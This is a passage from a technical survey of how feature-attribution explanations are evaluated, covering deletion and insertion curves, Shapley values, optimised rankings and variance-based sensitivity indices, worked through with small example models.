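Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least one of two features is present and 0 when both are absent. If both are present, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so leave-one-out gives both features zero, although removing the pair takes the output from 1 to 0. Adding each feature alone to the empty input gives each a score of 1, and these scores sum to twice the output to be explained. The elementary effect of either feature is 1 without the other and 0 with it, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. A standard deviation as large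 as the mean clearly indicates that an effect measured from a single starting point doesn't adequately describe the feature.

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, built a version of this for time-series forecasting. Two features were equally noisy copies of one hidden signal that drove the target, and six others were noise. They measured how much worse the forecast was without the pair, and what share of that loss each scoring method credited to the two copies. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, leave-one-out credited them with 50 percent, and a method that restores features in random order credited them with 104 percent. At a correlation of 0.20 the figures were 84 and 72 percent, but the results varied too much between runs for that difference to be meaningful.

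One explanation for why leave-one-out gives half here, but zero for the either-or model, is that Zhao and colleagues score the forecast by its squared error. If a forecaster averages two identical copies, removing one loses half the signal, which becomes a quarter when squared. The quarters for the two copies add up to the half measured by leave-one-out. On this account, the interaction comes from the squared error, since the forecaster only adds. Whether single removals are enough therefore depends on the quantity the tester records as well as on the model.

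The same pattern also occurs when nobody has planted it. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system that recommends AI models for a given task, tested the system's inputs by removing them one at a time (leave-one-out) and by computing Shapley-style averages. A candidate model's name and description each helped considerably alone, but each added much less when the other was present. The averages revealed this overlap, which leave-one-out had obscured.

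### A deletion curve is a single trajectory

A deletion test removes features one after another without putting them back. This seems to avoid the problem, because redundant features are eventually missing together. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, describe the test as a path from the input to the reference point. Each step changes one feature, so the path is a Morris trajectory, which takes d + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per feature.

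But it lacks both of Morris's randomisations. The path always starts from the full input, and the attribution under test fixes the order. There is also only one path, so the tester can't compute a standard deviation or tell whether a step would have had a different effect elsewhere. Hama and colleagues point out that the usual summary, the area under the curve, uses only one of the increments available for each feature, whereas the Shapley value is a weighted sum of all 2^(d−1) of them.

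When the attribution sets the order of removal, comparing two deletion curves partly means comparing two different experiments. Suppose one attribution of the three-feature model ranks the features 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3. For the first curve, the tester removes feature 1 while feature 2 is still present and records a drop of 1.5. For the second, the tester removes feature 1 after feature 2 and records a drop of 3. Sarpong and Commey show the same arrangement in their diagram of a generic evaluation, where the attribution's ranking determines which perturbations the tester runs.

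Running an insertion curve as well recovers more than one might expect. Inserting features in the order 1, 2, 3 and deleting them in the same order catches each interaction from opposite sides:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop at its step of the deletion curve | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Rise at its step of the insertion curve | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

The averages are the exact Shapley values. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that any order and its reverse together give exact Shapley values when no interaction involves more than two features. With ten features, that takes 22 runs instead of 1,024. Deleting features in one order passes through the same settings as inserting them in the reverse order, so testers who compute both curves already have the necessary outputs if both curves use the same reference values. According to Hama and colleagues,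 the original image tests replaced deleted pixels with a plain colour but inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the image, so the two curves belonged to different masked models.

For images, the number of runs is a serious obstacle. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 features if each pixel counts as one, so ten trajectories would need more than half a million runs. Grouping the pixels into 14 × 14 patches leaves 256 features and reduces the number of runs to 2,570, but it hides any differences between pixels in the same patch.

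### Does a local explanation need a wide search?

Someone could object that this requirement belongs to a different problem. The flood modeller wants to know about every plausible river, but the declined applicant wants to know about one application. Local analysis is a recognised branch of sensitivity analysis, so on this view a test of a local explanation has no reason to go near the corners of the cube.

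The objection is right about the model's original inputs, since explaining one refusal doesn't require surveying all possible applicants. But the masks around a single input form their own space, and in the three-feature model that space contains an interaction that reverses the ranking of two features. With ten features, leave-one-out evaluates 11 of the 1,024 masks, none with more than one feature missing. With 20 features, it evaluates 21 of 1,048,576. Masking a feature can also change its value by much more than the small changes a derivative describes, since replacing credit age with a reference applicant's value may change it by many years.

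Whether changing one feature at a time is a fair test also depends on what the attribution describes. If its numbers add up to the whole gap between the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference, it describes the effect of replacing every feature at once, and the tester can't check it by replacing features singly unless their effects add. A gradient describes only how the output responds to tiny changes near the input, so small changes to single features are a fair test of it. Changing one feature is also the right way to answer an applicant who asks whether correcting one entry in the file would have reversed the decision.

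A more practical form of the objection is harder to dismiss. Inputs with half the features replaced may look like nothing in the training data, and the model's output on them may be poor evidence of how it treats real cases. Zhao and colleagues encountered a similar problem. Rankings from random-order restoration beat leave-one-out rankings in 26 of 27 comparisons when they filled deleted entries with training averages, but the advantage did not persist when they inferred the missing values from the remaining entries.

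## What the area under a deletion or insertion curve measures

A deletion or insertion curve shows the model's output at each step along one path between the input and its reference values. Researchers usually compare attribution methods by the area under this curve, which depends on the features' separate effects, their interactions, and where the attribution ranks the features in each interaction.

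### The tests as algorithms

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective way to compare heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its attribution score. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by attribution.
2. Run the model on the intact image and record its score for the predicted class, f(x⁽⁰⁾).
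3. Replace the highest-ranked region with random noise, run the model again and record f(x⁽¹⁾).
4. Continue down the ranking for L steps, leaving the earlier regions replaced.
5. Average the drop from the original score over all the steps, and then over many images.

For one image, the result is the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = [1 / (L + 1)] × Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], summed over k = 0, …, L

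Samek and colleagues replaced regions of 9 × 9 pixels and stopped after 100, or 15.7 percent of the image. As a baseline, they also replaced regions in random order. On one of their three image collections, rankings based on the model's gradient did worse than the random order.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests that replace every pixel in the image. The deletion test sets the next N pixels in the ranking to zero, records the probability of the class, and repeats until the whole image is zero. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. The paper also proposed an attribution method, RISE, which scores a pixel by the model's average output over random masks that keep it. On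 the image classifier ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses gradients inside the network.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply the same idea with a single cut. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them for rationales, the snippets of text that an explanation marks as the basis for a prediction:

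comprehensiveness = f(whole text) − f(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = f(whole text) − f(rationale alone)

Under these formulas, high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. If an attribution gives every word a score, the tester takes the top k words as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the rationales human annotators marked in each dataset. Comprehensiveness is then the drop at one point of a deletion curve, and sufficiency is the remaining gap at one point of an insertion curve. To avoid relying on a single k, they also averaged each measure over cuts at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words.

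### Two orders for three features

The three-feature model used so far comes from a counterexample by Hama and colleagues, who leave the size of the interaction, A, unspecified. Here A is −1.5. The model's Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, which rank the features 1, 2, 3. The table compares that order with 1, 3, 2. Hama and colleagues define the area as the sum of the outputs along the curve. Joining the points with straight lines would subtract the same constant from that sum for every order.

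| Test and order | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Insertion, 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Deletion, 1, 2, 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Deletion, 1, 3, 2 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 9.5 |

The order 1, 3, 2 scores better than the Shapley order on insertion, where larger is better, but worse on deletion, where smaller is better. All four rows use the same model, input and reference values, and the curves for the two orders differ only at the point after the second step. That difference is also why comprehensiveness and sufficiency ranked the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} in opposite orders earlier. If the cut came after one feature, the two orders would tie on both measures.

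The example also contradicts a claim in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, which uses both tests on language models and removes 5 percent of the words or word fragments at each step. The paper argues that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound on both tests when the tester records changes in probability, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing features. This is true if the features' effects add. In the three-feature model, removing each feature alone from the full input ranks them 1, 3, 2. This order scores 9.5 on deletion, which is worse than 8.5. Feature 2 ranks last because feature 1 compensates when feature 2 is removed alone, but feature 1 is already gone by the second step of the deletion test, so removing feature 2 then lowers the output by 2.

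### When an interaction enters the sum

Hama and colleagues found an exact formula for the area. They start by splitting the masked model into one term for each set of features. For a single feature, the term Δ is the rise in output when the tester restores that feature alone. For a pair, it is their interaction:

Δ₁₂ = v(110) − v(100) − v(010) + v(000) = 3.5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = −1.5

Larger sets follow the same pattern of alternating signs. The output at any setting is the sum of the terms for all sets of kept inputs. This is the anchored decomposition, which goes back at least to Sobol' in 1969. It measures every effect from one fixed point, here the all-reference setting, whereas Hoeffding's decomposition averages over a distribution of the inputs.

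For d features, the insertion area is

AUC = Σ (d − last(u) + 1) × Δᵤ

where the sum runs over every set u of features, and last(u) is the position in the order at which the final member of u changes. For the empty set, last(u) is 0 and Δ is the output at the starting point, which is zero here.

The multiplier for a feature in position p is d − p + 1 because the curve's points are numbered from 0 to d and the feature is present from point p onward. A pair's interaction term is zero until both features are present. While feature 1 is in place and feature 2 still has its reference value, adding feature 2 to a set in the calculation of Δ₁₂ changes nothing, so the four outputs cancel in pairs. When feature 2 changes, the whole −1.5 appears and stays in every later output. The same cancellation holds for a set of any size with a missing feature.

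The formula gives the insertion areas in the table:

- order 1, 2, 3: (3 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (2 × −1.5) = 11
- order 1, 3, 2: (3 × 3) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (1 × −1.5) = 11.5

Moving feature 2 to the end lowers the contribution of the separate effects from 14 to 13, but the negative interaction then counts once instead of twice, which adds 1.5. For a general A, the area is 14 + 2A before the move and 13 + A after it, so the best insertion order contradicts the Shapley values whenever A lies between −2 and −1. More generally, an order scores well on insertion if it completes positive interactions early and leaves at least one member of each negative interaction until late. A feature that largely duplicates another can therefore belong near the end of the best insertion order, even if its effect alone is large.

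On a deletion curve, an interaction disappears as soon as the first of its features is deleted. If first(u) is the position of that feature in the deletion order, the area is the sum of first(u) × Δᵤ, which gives 8.5 and 9.5 for the two orders. The deletion and insertion tests therefore count the same interaction a different number of times.

Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area removes much of the conflict. It follows from the two formulas that, if no interaction involves more than two features, the difference equals

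Σ (d + 1 − 2pᵢ) × φᵢ

where pᵢ is feature i's position and φᵢ its Shapley value. Sorting by Shapley value makes this sum as large as possible. In the example the difference is 2.5 for the order 1, 2, 3 and 2 for the order 1, 3, 2, so the Shapley order wins the combined test. With interactions among three or more features, or with different reference values for the two curves, the guarantee no longer holds.

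### The score of a random order

An area means little without knowing what an uninformative ranking would score. If the tester shuffles the features, a set with |u| members is complete, on average, at position

|u| (d + 1) / (|u| + 1)

On average, a single feature changes halfway through, at position (d + 1)/2, the last feature of a pair changes two thirds of the way through, and the last feature of a triple changes three quarters of the way through.

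Image classifiers usually give a class almost no probability once the image is blank, so measuring the area down to zero makes sense. In regression, where a model predicts a quantity such as a price, neither end of the curve need be near zero. Hama and colleagues therefore measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends. For insertion,

ABC = AUC − [(d + 1)/2] × [output at the start + output at the end]

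The deletion score here is the area below the line and above the curve, so a larger value is better on both tests. The correction subtracts the same constant for every feature order, so it shifts the zero point without changing the ranking of methods.

If the model is additive, zero is what a random order scores on average. Each feature arrives halfway along on average, so the expected curve is the straight line itself. With interactions, the expected insertion score is

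E(ABC) = [(d + 1)/2] × Σ [(1 − |u|) / (|u| + 1)] × Δᵤ

with the sum over all non-empty sets. The factor is 0 for single features, −1/3 for pairs and −1/2 for triples. Interactions arrive late, so positive ones pull the expected curve below the line and negative ones push it above.

In the three-feature model, the line accounts for an area of 2 × 4.5 = 9. The six possible insertion orders score 11, 11.5, 10, 9.5, 9.5 and 8.5, which average 10. A random order therefore scores on average +1 on insertion and −1 on deletion, although it contains no information about the model. Hama and colleagues prove that these two expected scores cancel whatever the interactions, if both tests use the same pair of endpoints. They suggest adding the two scores when a tester has no reason to favour one test.

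### When the Shapley order is best

For an additive model, ranking features by their separate effects, which are also their Shapley values, gives the best order on both tests. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for linear models, the attribution methods that are optimal for deletion are also optimal for insertion.

Hama and colleagues extend the result to any increasing function of an additive model. One example is logistic regression, which adds up a score in log-odds and then converts the total into a probability. The conversion is nonlinear, so the probabilities contain interactions of every order. But it is also increasing, so if feature 1 adds more to the total than feature 2, restoring feature 1 raises the probability at least as much as restoring feature 2 would, whatever else is present. Swapping two adjacent features to put the larger effect first therefore never lowers the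 curve, and repeated swaps lead to the Shapley order.

The three-feature model is outside this class, because feature 2 has a larger effect than feature 3 when feature 1 is absent and a smaller effect when feature 1 is present. A neural network can contain many such reversals, so a tester can't assume that a good approximation to the Shapley values will produce the best area.

### House prices and electron collisions

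In practice, ordering features by Shapley value did well on two datasets. Hama and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict house prices in Bangalore from 38 features, 36 of them yes-or-no. For each of 391 held-out houses, they found the 20 closest real houses that differed in at least 12 features, and chose the one with the most different predicted price as the reference. This gave them a difference in predicted price worth explaining while limiting how unrealistic mixtures of the two houses would be.

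The second network predicted the invariant mass of a pair of electrons from 16 measurements of collisions at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The test used 2,000 collisions, again with a nearby reference that had a very different prediction, but this time all 16 measurements had to differ. Sixteen features are few enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly, from 2¹⁶ = 65,536 settings. For the houses, Kernel SHAP estimated them from 120,000 samples.

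The table gives the average area between the curve and the line. The unit for the houses is 10 million rupees, and the unit for the collisions is GeV, which physicists use for energy and mass. A larger area is better in every column.

| Method | Houses, insertion | Houses, deletion | Collisions, insertion | Collisions, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
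| Integrated gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 | 17.3 | 15.8 |
| Input × gradient | 0.206 | 0.185 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| Random order | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Kernel SHAP had the best or nearly the best score in every column. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input, came close with much less computation. On the houses, it trailed clearly for insertion (by 0.057, with a standard error of 0.007) but negligibly for deletion (by 0.001, with a standard error of 0.003). Apart from random order, the two lowest-scoring methods do not use the reference point, so a test built around that point puts them at a disadvantage.

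Hama and colleagues also paired the collisions at random, so the two members of a pair could be far apart. A random order of features then scored 3.8 on insertion and −3.8 on deletion, each more than ten standard errors from zero. The two scores cancel, as their theorem predicts, which means that interactions alone were shifting both. For Kernel SHAP, the correlation between insertion and deletion scores for individual explanations was 0.82 with the nearby references but −0.28 with the random pairs, so running only one test on the random pairs would have revealed little about how the same explanation did on the other.

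### Searching for the best order

Comparing existing methods does not show how far the winner is from the best possible score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, pointed out that a tester can search directly for the explanation that scores best, because the metric needs only the model and a ranking. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already treated finding an explanation as a search for the set of words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

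Zhou and Shah used beam search, which builds a ranking of words from the top down. At each step it extends every partial ranking by each possible next word, scores the results, and keeps the best 100. They applied it to a classifier of film-review sentences, which averaged 19 words, and scored each ranking by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, both averaged over every possible cut. Beam search reached 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for random scores.

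Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, did the same for images with a framework called TRACE. They start from the fact that the curves depend only on how an attribution ranks the features. In the three-feature model, the scores (2.25, 1.25, 1) and (100, 2, 1) give identical curves, although the second list greatly overstates feature 1's share of the output. For a declined applicant, an attribution could therefore assign nearly all of the gap to credit age when the true share was 60 percent, and score no worse on these tests. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* makes the same criticism and proposes a score that penalizes magnitudes that don't match the model's response.

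Only the ranking of the patches affects the score, so an image cut into 49 patches has 49! different explanations, about 6 × 10⁶². Wang and Wang prove that finding the best order is NP-hard by relating it to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. No known method solves every problem of this kind efficiently, so they used simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps two patches in the order and keeps the swap if the score improves. Early on, it also accepts some swaps that worsen the score, which helps it escape orders that no single swap can improve.

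They tested how close the annealed orders came to the optimum by cutting images into only 16 patches and finding the best set to delete for each number of patches. The annealed orders almost matched this benchmark. No single order can beat it, because an order can only add to the patches already deleted, while the benchmark uses the best set of each size, whether or not it includes the smaller sets.

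Wang and Wang compared the search with eight attribution methods on six image classifiers, using 49 patches per image. They scored each ranking by the area when the least important patches are removed first minus the area when the most important are removed first. This equals the insertion area minus the deletion area if both use the same reference value. The search scored higher than every attribution method on all six networks, with every reference value. On ResNet-18, it scored between 31.7 and 33.8, depending on the reference value, and the best attribution method scored between 16.2 and 17.4.

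They also object to how researchers have validated these metrics. Some had checked whether a new version of the deletion test ranked a few well-known attribution methods consistently. This is circular, because the test is supposed to judge those methods, and the conclusion depends on which methods the researcher picks. For example, replacing pixels with blur instead of zeros changed the curves only a little for Grad-CAM's smooth heatmaps, but a lot for pixel-level gradients.

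### What a high score shows

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, turned the area into a training objective. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels of any image given to the classifier. During training, the program picks a random number k, keeps the k pixels that the second network ranks highest, replaces the rest, and adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's probability for its original prediction. Averaged over random values of k, this objective is the insertion area. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had optimised the curves directly before, although Zhou and Shah had done so, as had Wang and Wang, by searching separately for each input. Ra-NEM adds speed, because once trained it ranks an image in a single pass, about 3,000 times faster than RISE.

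On 1,000 images and four classifiers, Ra-NEM's insertion area minus deletion area averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Ra-NEM ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking from what it learned in training, whereas most of the other methods work on each new image directly.

Their theory assumes what they call monotonicity, which they concede is arguably unrealistic for many real models. The best set of k features must be contained in the best set of k + 1, so that one ranking can be optimal at every size. The three-feature model satisfies this, since the best single feature to keep is 1 and the best pair is {1, 3}. The best single feature to delete is also 1, but the best pair to delete is {1, 2}, so even here no single ranking is best on both tests. Møller and colleagues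 treat the two areas as complements when the reference value is the same, but their formula for the deletion curve removes the least important features first. The usual deletion test removes the most important features first, and different rankings can then be best for the two areas.

If a ranking was optimised for a metric, a high score on that metric shows mainly that the optimisation worked. The usual worry is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In this case, the ranking might exploit quirks of the classifier. Wang and Wang found signs of this when they searched for the order of deleting small patches that made the probability fall fastest. The resulting heatmaps looked like noise, probably because removing a few small patches can confuse a classifier even if it didn't rely on anything in them. With 16 large patches, the best deletions made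 visual sense.

Other evidence is more reassuring. Zhou and Shah checked their optimised explanations on several related metrics and on tests with known answers. The explanations were competitive, and there was no strong evidence that the search was exploiting the model. Ra-NEM also did well on a test it wasn't trained for, which measures the share of an image the tester has to replace before the predicted class changes. For ResNet50 the share was 17 percent with Ra-NEM's ranking and 24 percent with RISE's. But that test still replaces pixels in ranked order, so it is far from independent of the one Ra-NEM was trained for.

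Zhou and Shah argue that if a metric really measures the quality of an explanation, researchers should search for the explanation that maximises it and stop inventing others. Anyone unwilling to accept that explanation must want something the metric leaves out. The formulas for insertion and deletion leave out at least the sizes of the scores and each feature's effect in settings that aren't on the path. Somebody who wants to know how much each feature contributed needs both, although a large insertion area is good evidence for somebody who only wants a short list of pixels that restores the prediction.

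The best attainable score is still useful because it lets us place a raw area between the score of a random order and the optimum. By that standard, the attribution methods in Wang and Wang's comparison did badly, but the reason is uncertain. If the patches had interacted only in pairs, exact Shapley values would have given the best possible combined score. When all masks are equally likely, RISE approximates main effects, which would then rank the patches in the same order. But RISE scored only 14.5 to 16.0 on ResNet-18, about half of what the search achieved. Either its smoothed and randomly sampled masks gave poor estimates, or interactions among three or more patches matter a great deal in these networks. Wang and Wang didn't include exact Shapley values in the comparison, so we can't distinguish between these explanations from their scores.

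## Splitting output variance into main effects and interactions

The searches for the best deletion order left open how much interactions matter in an image classifier. Sensitivity analysts address this kind of question by varying all the inputs, measuring the variance of the output (its average squared distance from its mean), and dividing that variance among the inputs and their combinations. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, say that many analysts regard variance-based measures as the gold standard because these measures require no assumptions about the form of the model and account for interactions.

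### From averages to a variance identity

Suppose that the d inputs are independent, so that knowing one tells the analyst nothing about the others. The analyst can then write the model f as a sum of components, each built from averages:

1. The constant f₀ is the mean output over all the inputs.
2. The main effect fᵢ(xᵢ) is the mean output when input i has the value xᵢ, minus f₀.
3. The pair component fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the mean output when both inputs have those values, minus f₀ and the two main effects.
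4. Larger sets follow the same pattern. The analyst fixes the inputs in the set, averages over the rest, and subtracts every component that belongs to a smaller set inside it.

The component for all d inputs is whatever remains, so the sum is exact:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x₁, …, x_d)

Every component except f₀ averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, whatever values the others have. For example, averaging f₁₂ over input 2 gives the mean output for a given x₁ minus f₀ and f₁(x₁), and this difference is zero by step 2.

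This property makes the components uncorrelated. Take f₁ and f₁₂. Input 2 appears in only one of them. Since the inputs are independent, the analyst can average the product f₁ × f₁₂ over input 2 first while holding input 1 fixed. During that step f₁ is a constant and f₁₂ averages to zero, so the product averages to zero as well. Any two different components differ in at least one input, so the argument works for all of them. Squaring the sum and averaging therefore leaves no cross terms:

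Var(f) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…d

where each V is the variance of one component. With dependent inputs the cross terms need not vanish, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*.

The switches of a masked model are independent if the tester decides whether to keep each feature by a separate coin toss, even if the features themselves are correlated, as the two counts of credit inquiries were. The decomposition does not require real randomness either. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices* (Sobol’ and Kucherenko, 2009) defines the same quantities as plain integrals over the input space. For a masked model, the probabilities are just the weights the tester gives to the masks.

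### First-order and total indices

Dividing each part by the total variance gives a share. Ten inputs have 1,023 such shares, too many to read, so analysts usually report two numbers per input. The first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

where Y is the output and E[Y | Xᵢ] is its mean when input i has a given value. The numerator measures how much that mean moves as input i changes, which is Vᵢ, the variance of the main effect.

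The total index, which Homma and Saltelli proposed in 1996, reverses the roles:

Tᵢ = E[ Var(Y | X₋ᵢ) ] / Var(Y) = 1 − Var( E[Y | X₋ᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

Here X₋ᵢ stands for every input except i. The analyst fixes these other inputs, measures the output variance that input i still causes, and averages it over the other inputs' settings. This adds up the shares of every component that contains input i.

The gap Tᵢ − Sᵢ is therefore the share of variance due to interactions that involve input i. If it's zero, the input's effect is the same whatever values the other inputs take. A large gap means that the effect depends heavily on the other inputs, but doesn't identify which ones. The first-order indices add up to 1 only if the model has no interactions. If it has interactions, the first-order indices add up to less than 1 and the total indices to more than 1, because an interaction between two inputs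 is included in the total index of both.

### The three-feature model again

Suppose the tester keeps each feature of v(z) = 3z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ − 1.5z₁z₂ with probability one half, so that all eight settings are equally likely. The mean output is 2.625. Keeping feature 1 raises the mean by 2.25, so its main effect is +1.125 when it is kept and −1.125 when it is dropped, with a variance of 1.125² = 1.266. The main effects of features 2 and 3 are ±0.625 and ±0.5, with variances of 0.391 and 0.250.

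The interaction component is −0.375 when features 1 and 2 are both kept or both replaced, and +0.375 when only one is kept. Its variance is 0.141. The four variances add up to 2.047, which matches the variance computed directly from the eight outputs.

| Feature | Main-effect variance | First-order index | Variance including the interaction | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.266 | 0.618 | 1.406 | 0.687 |
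| 2 | 0.391 | 0.191 | 0.531 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.122 | 0.250 | 0.122 |

The interaction accounts for 0.141/2.047, or about 7 percent, of the variance, and the main effects account for the other 93 percent. The interaction still made leave-one-out from the full input rank feature 3 above feature 2, whereas both indices rank feature 2 higher.

All these numbers can be computed from the elementary effects in Morris screening. For a switch that is on half the time, the main-effect variance is the squared mean elementary effect divided by 4, and the interaction part is the squared standard deviation of the elementary effects divided by 4. For feature 2, the main-effect variance is 1.25²/4 = 0.391 and the interaction part is 0.75²/4 = 0.141. Morris's two summary statistics therefore separate main effects from interactions, as the variance indices do.

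Variance shares are on a different scale from attributions. Feature 1 has a Shapley value of 2.25, half of the 4.5 to be explained, but a first-order index of 62 percent, because variance squares the effects and so gives large ones a greater share. Squaring also removes the sign. A tester can therefore compare the features' ranking by index with their ranking by absolute attribution score, but not the sizes of the indices and scores.

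In the either-or model, where the output is 1 if at least one of two features is present, the two main effects and the interaction each account for a third of the variance. Each feature has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3.

### Which index answers which question

Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008) define the ranking question in *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* by imagining that every input has a true but unknown value and that each would cost the same to measure. The question is which input the analyst should measure first to reduce the output's variance the most. The best choice on average is the input with the highest first-order index. They call this choice a gamble, since the true value of some other input might turn out to reduce the variance more.

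The total index is the right measure for deciding which inputs can be fixed. If Tᵢ is zero, the average of Var(Y | X₋ᵢ) is zero. Since a variance can't be negative, Var(Y | X₋ᵢ) must then be zero at every setting of the other inputs (strictly, at every setting with positive probability), so input i has no effect anywhere. A first-order index of zero doesn't guarantee this.

Saltelli and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a sum of four products, Y = Ω₁Z₁ + Ω₂Z₂ + Ω₃Z₃ + Ω₄Z₄, in which all eight inputs are uncertain. Each Z is centred on zero, so positive and negative values of Z₄ cancel and the mean output stays at zero whatever value Ω₄ takes. The first-order index of Ω₄ is therefore zero. Its total index is 0.578, because Ω₄ determines how strongly Z₄ affects the output. An analyst who fixed Ω₄ because its first-order index is zero would ignore an input involved in more than half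 of the variance. The first-order indices of all eight inputs add up to only 0.20.

Both questions come up when people interpret explanations. Putting credit age at the top of a refused applicant's list answers the ranking question. Concluding from a near-zero score that a feature made no difference answers the fixing question, but the score alone can't support that conclusion. Suppose a masked model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. Restoring a feature raises the output by 1 if the other is absent and lowers it by 1 if the other is present, so both Shapley values are zero. Both first-order indices are also zero, but both total indices are 1 because switching either feature always changes the output.

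### Estimating the indices with two matrices

With ten features, analysts can run all 1,024 masks and calculate the indices exactly. For larger problems, they estimate the indices by sampling. They draw two independent N × d matrices, A and B, in which each row is one setting of all d inputs. For each input i, they then build Cᵢ, a copy of A with column i taken from B.

A row of A and the same row of Cᵢ differ only in input i. For two independent draws of the same quantity, half the mean squared difference equals the variance, so half the mean squared difference between these outputs estimates the variance that input i causes with the others fixed. That is the numerator of the total index:

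Tᵢ ≈ [1/(2N)] × Σ [ f(A)ⱼ − f(Cᵢ)ⱼ ]² / Var(Y)

where j runs over the rows. A row of B and the same row of Cᵢ share only input i. Half their mean squared difference estimates the variance that remains after accounting for the main effect of i, so subtracting it from the total gives the first-order index:

Sᵢ ≈ { Var(Y) − [1/(2N)] × Σ [ f(B)ⱼ − f(Cᵢ)ⱼ ]² } / Var(Y)

The analyst needs N runs for A, N for B and N for each of the d hybrids, or N(d + 2) in total.

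For example, a row of A might be 101 and the same row of B 011. In the three-feature model, the output for 101 is 4. Taking feature 1 from B gives 001 and an output of 1, which adds (4 − 1)²/2 = 4.5 to the sum for feature 1. Taking feature 2 from B gives 111 and an output of 4.5, which adds 0.125 to the sum for feature 2. Feature 3 has the same value in both rows, so swapping it changes nothing and wastes a run. With on-off masks and even odds, this happens in half of all swaps. A tester who needs only total indices can avoid it by dropping B and flipping each switch, one at a time, in every row of A. The mean squared change, divided by 4, then estimates the same numerator using N(d + 1) runs. This is the radial version of Morris screening with a different summary statistic.

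The total estimator comes from Michiel Jansen (1999). Puy and colleagues compared it with seven others while randomly varying conditions such as the test function, the input distributions, the number of inputs (3 to 100) and the number of runs (10 to 1,000). It was among the most accurate at both ranking the inputs and approximating the true values. In *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2020), Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues found that the two-matrix design outperformed designs with more matrices, so adding matrices doesn't seem to help.

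People in machine learning already use nearly the same calculation. Permutation importance measures how much a model's squared prediction error grows after shuffling one feature's values across the dataset. If the target is the model's own output and the features are independent, it equals twice the output variance times the total index. Yeste, Melsen and colleagues (2026), in *Technical note*, tested the relation on three models of river catchments in northern Germany. They trained random forests and neural networks to imitate each model, and permutation importance in these imitations reproduced the order and relative sizes of the total indices. Mean absolute SHAP values reproduced the order. These are averages over many inputs, so the agreement doesn't show that the SHAP values for any one input are right.

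### What gradients can rule out

Many attribution methods use the model's gradient, its partial derivative for each input. Sobol' and Kucherenko proved a link between derivatives and total indices. If the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the squared derivative has a finite average, then

Tᵢ ≤ νᵢ / (π² D), where νᵢ is the average of (∂f/∂xᵢ)² over all the inputs

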